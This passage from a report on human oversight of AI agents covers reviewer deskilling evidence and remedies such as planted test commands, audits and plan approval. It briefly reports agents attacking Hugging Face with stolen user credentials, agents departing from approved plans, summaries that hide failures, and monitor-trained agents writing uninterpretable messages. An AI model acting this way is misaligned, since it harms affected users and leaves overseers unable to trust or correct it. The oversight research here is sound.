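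Identifiers work best for agents that stay within their permitted routes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used its real users' credentials, so some of their actions would have appeared under those users' accounts. Labels can also mislead investigators. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its description of the incident on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up the outside server the agents used and labelled it CyberGym, the name of an existing security test. An identifier would need proof of who issued it, and a service would need to refuse or at least question agents without that proof. An agent logged in as a person might still get past that check.

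A duty to notify applies only once someone knows that something has happened, and its usefulness depends on who must be told and about what. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of its software store about the flaw that agents had exploited. It had no evident reason at the time to warn Hugging Face. A duty to report serious near misses to a regulator would have covered the June and early July events, and an outsider might have asked why isolated agents had a message board. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases include only incidents that become public, and mostly ones that occur after release, so others seldom learn from failures that companies discover internally.

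METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents with deep access to the company's records, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. These investigations would help people learn more from an attack but would rarely stop one in progress.

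Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit what they share with each other. The partner's logs may contain its own customers' details, and the retailer would not want a supplier to study its defences. Limited sharing can still work. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. But finding such patterns requires enough similar cases, and an unusual sequence of firewall changes across two companies might occur only once.

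Some information would stay hidden even with full cooperation. An AI model's written reasoning does not always match what it then does. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents to satisfy a monitor could lead them to write messages people can't interpret. If a stranger copies the partner's data through the open firewall and never uses it, the copying may look like ordinary traffic in both companies' logs.

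## Whether training and design can preserve attention and skill

A reviewer with complete records still has to understand them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents gradually weakens a reviewer's ability to do so, because people get less practice at the work and pay less attention to it. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers and employers to put as much effort into supporting the reviewer as into improving the agent.

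The argument covers several kinds of damage. An engineer's attention may fade during an evening of permission prompts and return after a night's sleep. Skill at reading firewall rules would probably fade only after months of disuse, and sleep wouldn't restore it. A new engineer who has always worked with an agent may never acquire the skill. Evidence for one of these problems is of little use in judging the others, but Mitchell and colleagues draw on evidence about all of them, including developers' accounts of boredom and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

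Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they do not measure it. A tired reviewer approves whatever sounds fluent. If the agent's developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the model on them, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful.

People learned when to trust search engines, so they might also learn when to trust agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but we can't infer from it how much skill people lose.

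### Operators who no longer operate

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the role of operators in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft as computers took over routine control. Designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who only watches may become an inexperienced one. Automation usually fails when something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than average when they have had the least practice.

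Knowledge, like manual skill, fades without frequent use, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Plant operators also need time to build a mental picture of the plant's current state, and some arrived up to half an hour before a shift to do so. An engineer woken by an alert at three in the morning has to make a decision about a firewall without that preparation.

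Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned through manual work, which later operators would lack. In the university SOC, the analysts who corrected the Companion knew about students' tunnels from working on that campus. An analyst hired next year might mostly see the Companion's drafts.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely. She based this on earlier studies and industrial experience, and did not estimate how fast skill fades. Her argument also mostly concerns people who have to take control of a process within minutes. An engineer who reviews a firewall change only needs to recognise a bad rule, and that ability may last longer than the ability to write a good one from memory.

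### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the appointment date determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the tool's introduction.

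Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged more than 27 years of experience.

The study was observational, and several things changed at once. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall in detection remained after an adjustment for age and sex. The effect of workload is harder to rule out. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on AI and human judgement, adds that the study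 did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure, which matter most to patients, hardly changed.

A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

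| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before, although they had done better while using it. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so this result comes mainly from the other four.

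The two studies, both of which Mori worked on, conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors in Norway includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Skill loss among experts is therefore possible but unproven, and the two studies together give little reason to be sure that it happens within months.

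### Programmers learning with an assistant

Evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers can assign learners at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

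The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, but four of the 26 without it did not.

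The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to oversight. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The quiz had no code-writing questions, so that syntax errors, which are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search, would affect scores less.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything scored 39% on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65% and took less than three minutes longer. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may simply have preferred to ask about concepts.

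The experiment measured what people learned in one sitting and didn't test whether experienced engineers forget what they already know. It also used a chat assistant, so people had to at least type a question. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, but they didn't test one. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Tamkin is employed. Anthropic presents the result as a problem for oversight, though that conclusion doesn't obviously help it sell its coding agent.

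*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when help was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among users linked to elite contests. The study's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to practise more, not to avoid practising. Employers could similarly test engineers without AI before letting them approve an agent's changes.

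### What we know about security analysts

Measurements of skill loss among security analysts are hard to find. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that an analyst who has lost skill may be unable to step in when an AI tool misreads a situation, but it supports the warning with studies from medicine and other fields. It also raises the concern that if AI does all the basic scanning, triage and log reading, juniors will lose the work that makes them experts. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, lists the effect of automation on operators' skills as a question for research.

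The closest evidence is indirect. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught more attacks than their seniors, perhaps because they read reported emails more often. This fits Bainbridge's claim that knowledge depends on recent use, but the trial did not involve AI. Banstola and colleagues analysed what analysts kept and changed in the Companion's drafts for 108 tickets. To detect a loss of skill, they would have needed to give the same analysts tickets to solve without the Companion, before and after those four months.

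Employers are unlikely to notice the loss of skill from their ordinary records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that workplace data mostly capture how people use skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale. A dashboard in a security operations center, for example, counts closed tickets but doesn't show whether the analyst could have closed them without AI. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

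So the case for acting now is mostly precautionary. Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies and recommend using several together, but their position paper reports no trial of the combination. Researchers have tried a few on security tasks or with people who use coding agents. The rest come from other fields.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An analyst who sees only an AI's verdict can either accept it or investigate from scratch. Supporting evidence gives the analyst something quicker to check. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation about a security alert. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation. Two senior analysts had determined the correct answers beforehand.

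The first style was a confidence bar, and the second was a rationale of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the alert's source not being on a list of known threats, which would have made the alert matter less. A hybrid showed the confidence bar and let the participant open the rationale.

| Style | Correct judgements | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed first judgement |
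|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual styles both beat the two simpler ones, but the difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual could be due to chance. The extra time was trivial, but participants rated the counterfactual as much harder work, which might matter after two hundred alerts in a shift. Participants read the rationales fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. With the confidence bar alone, 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details.

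These are large effects for a change of layout, and they come from actual security tasks. But each percentage is based on 96 judgements, half of them by students, and participants averaged about 20 seconds on each alert, when a real one might take an analyst ten minutes. Every group saw an explanation, so we can't tell whether the confidence bar helped or did harm. The results also don't separate out the alerts the AI got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight. An explanation could raise the overall score just by persuading people to accept good advice. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and calls the recommendations preliminary.

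For the firewall repair, a useful counterfactual would be "if this rule admitted only the new version's addresses, payroll would stay closed". From this, the engineer learns what is at stake and what to ask for instead. But if the agent that wants the change also writes the explanation, it may repeat its own mistake or an attacker's instructions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can mislead people and make them trust a system too much. The list of affected services should therefore come from the firewall software or from an inventory, which somebody would have to keep up to date.

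### Asking for a judgement first

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. An interface can prevent this by hiding the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. The organisation can also use these records to measure how often reviewers changed a right answer to match a wrong AI verdict.

Bono's trial suggests that the gain from judging emails before seeing the AI's verdict could be large, since analysts missed far more attacks when they saw a false "not malicious" verdict than when they saw none. The trial did not test this directly, because the control group never saw the verdict. An analyst who has correctly called an email malicious might still back down when the AI disagrees. Sending disagreements to a second analyst would guard against that.

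This method requires the analyst to read every case properly, which loses much of the time the AI was meant to save. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users tend to dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI. A SOC could limit the method to serious cases, or use it on a random tenth of the queue to test its analysts' own judgement.

A permission prompt is harder to adapt because the proposed command is the agent's answer. Before showing the command, software could ask the engineer which machines need access to the database. If the engineer enters the new version's addresses and the agent proposes to admit every address, the software can point out the mismatch. This requires the engineer to diagnose part of the fault, which they had hoped to delegate, but it also gives them practice.

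Requiring engineers to type a reason is easier to add but probably much less effective. Bainbridge observed that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer answering the thirtieth prompt of the evening can type "looks fine" just as automatically.

### Approving whole plans

An agent can present one plan for a task instead of asking about thirty commands, or it can finish a unit of work in a safe copy and show all the changes together. The reviewer then makes fewer decisions and sees how the steps fit together. Coding-agent users reject a far larger share of plans than of single commands, which is evidence that they engage with the plans. It doesn't show that they catch dangerous steps, because nobody planted any in those plans to test whether users would find them.

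An agent can also depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approval would be a stronger safeguard if software enforced it. Suppose the engineer approves "add the new version's addresses to the payment rule and change nothing else". Software could then block any tool call that touches another setting or a wider range of addresses, and the agent would have to ask for new approval. But a person or model would have to translate the approved sentence into precise limits, and a model could get them wrong.

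Reviewing finished changes in a batch avoids that problem because the reviewer sees the exact values. It might also catch some harmful combinations. In the earlier example, three agents exposed the customer records over three days through changes that each looked sensible. A reviewer who saw every change affecting those records on one page would have had a fair chance of spotting the exposure. But the retailer would have had to hold Monday's change until Wednesday, and an agent repairing a payment service can't wait that long.

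### Planting test cases

Airport screening software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, waits for the screener's answer, and then reveals that it was a test. People tend to miss targets that are rare, and the test images make targets more frequent. They also give screeners practice and immediate feedback, and let airports measure how many targets screeners catch. Laboratory work offers some support for this approach. In later visual-search experiments, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report rare ones afterwards.

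If an engineer answers 2,000 permission prompts a month, replacing one in fifty with a harmless imitation of a dangerous command would create 40 tests, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes each. If the engineer caught 20, the true catch rate would probably lie between 35% and 65%. That range is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish this engineer's rate from that of Anthropic's testers. Ten engineers would take 400 tests, enough to estimate the team's average catch rate to within about five percentage points.

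Anthropic's experiment used planted commands to measure people's performance in something close to security work, so the measuring half of this remedy has been shown to work. The experiment did not test whether regular planting improves that performance. Anthropic also did not tell testers what they had missed, which is presumably what they would learn from.

Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failures will teach the operator not to trust the system. This objection applies more to agents than to airports, because a fake gun is blamed on the passenger, while a fake dangerous command seems to be the agent's fault. Telling the engineer at once that it was a test should help. Fakes could also far outnumber real dangers. If one prompt in a thousand is really dangerous, the engineer in this example would see two real dangers and 40 fakes a month. Nearly every suspicious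 command would then be a drill, and an engineer might start to treat it as one. This does little harm at the prompt, since refusing a drill takes the same click as refusing a real danger, but it could make people slower to report what they saw.

The tests also have to resemble real dangers. Engineers would soon learn to recognise a fixed set of examples, and their scores would rise without any change in how they handled unfamiliar ones, so someone with security expertise has to keep writing new tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers may use test results to judge performance, which would give reviewers a reason to refuse anything that looks odd.

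### Reviewing a few decisions in depth

A senior engineer can pick approved actions at random and investigate each one thoroughly by checking the logs and the affected services and talking to the person who approved it. People have a reason to read what they approve if they know that any approval may be discussed later, and they learn from the discussion. Mitchell and colleagues also propose comparing the agent's summary of its work with the raw logs, to catch summaries that leave out failures.

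A small random sample would probably miss a rare danger like the open firewall, but it can reveal common faults. If one approval in ten was careless, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. Reviewing 30 approvals a month at half an hour each takes 15 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend learning how a team handles approvals.

Accountants and hospitals have long used audits like this, but using them to check approvals of agents' actions remains a proposal. The reviewer's own judgement needs checking too, because a senior engineer who no longer reads firewall rules may agree with a mistaken approval.

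### Practising without AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose regular work without AI, and rotation between tasks to limit fatigue. For analysts, this could mean working one shift in ten without the Companion. If a ticket takes 10 minutes by hand and 6 with the tool, the average time per ticket would rise from 6 to 6.4 minutes, or about 7%.

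The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. After the tool arrived, the centres still did 47% of the procedures in the study without it, because it was off on alternate dates, yet detection on those days was lower than before the tool arrived. If the doctors lost skill, they did so despite far more unaided practice than one shift in ten. The fall may instead have come from workload or a change in patients, in which case the study isn't evidence about practice. Doctors may also have made less effort on days when the tool was off, which more practice without it wouldn't fix.

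The rule is also hard to enforce. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the second pilot reduced the figure only to about 25%, so the researchers changed platforms and checked screen recordings. An analyst with a long queue has more reason to use AI than those programmers did. The SOC would probably have to switch the tool off for that shift and expect analysts to handle fewer tickets.

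Drills prepare people for rare emergencies better than ordinary shifts do, since operators don't see the whole firewall system fail in a normal month. Bainbridge noted that trainers can't simulate faults they haven't thought of, so people should practise general ways of finding a cause instead of memorising responses. Drills should include problems like the part of Amazon's October 2025 outage for which engineers had no established procedure. Practising recovery may not help much with permission prompts, however.

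Employers can also try to change how people use AI without taking it away. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds of asking for an answer and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half. An increase of that size would raise a 50% success rate to about 60%.

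Another group could earn 10 points for a correct answer without help or with only general guidance, and 1 point after asking for the full solution. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that this changed either result. A SOC could easily copy their message, for example by telling an analyst each Friday that she had opened the evidence for 12 of the 200 drafts she accepted. But people learning fractions soon find out whether their answers are right, and those who signed up for the online exercise had no queue of work waiting, so we can only guess whether the message would work on analysts.

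### Sorting mammograms by risk

The most impressive example of people and AI sharing a review task comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this arrangement or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest score. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas, but they decided whom to call back.

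In trial results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms. A follow-up found no more cancers between screenings in the AI group than in the other group, a count that includes cancers radiologists had missed. So a system can direct people's attention, reduce their workload and leave the decision with them without making the results worse. But the trial didn't test how well the radiologists who used AI would read without it afterwards.

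The retailer could copy the arrangement by having one engineer review ordinary changes and two review any change to a shared firewall rule, but it could not assume similar results. Radiologists train for years to answer one question about one kind of image, and most of the information they need is in the image. A developer approves many kinds of commands, often without seeing which systems they affect, while trying to get something else done. An attacker would also disguise harmful activity to fool the software, which tumours don't do.

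The biggest difference is that radiologists find out whether they were right. A biopsy settles most alarms within weeks, and a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually. Radiologists learn from those outcomes, which also gave the AI's developers a large store of past images with known answers for building the risk score. A developer who approves a bad firewall rule may never hear about it, and the retailer has no archive of past commands labelled "dangerous" for testing how well its own system sorts them.
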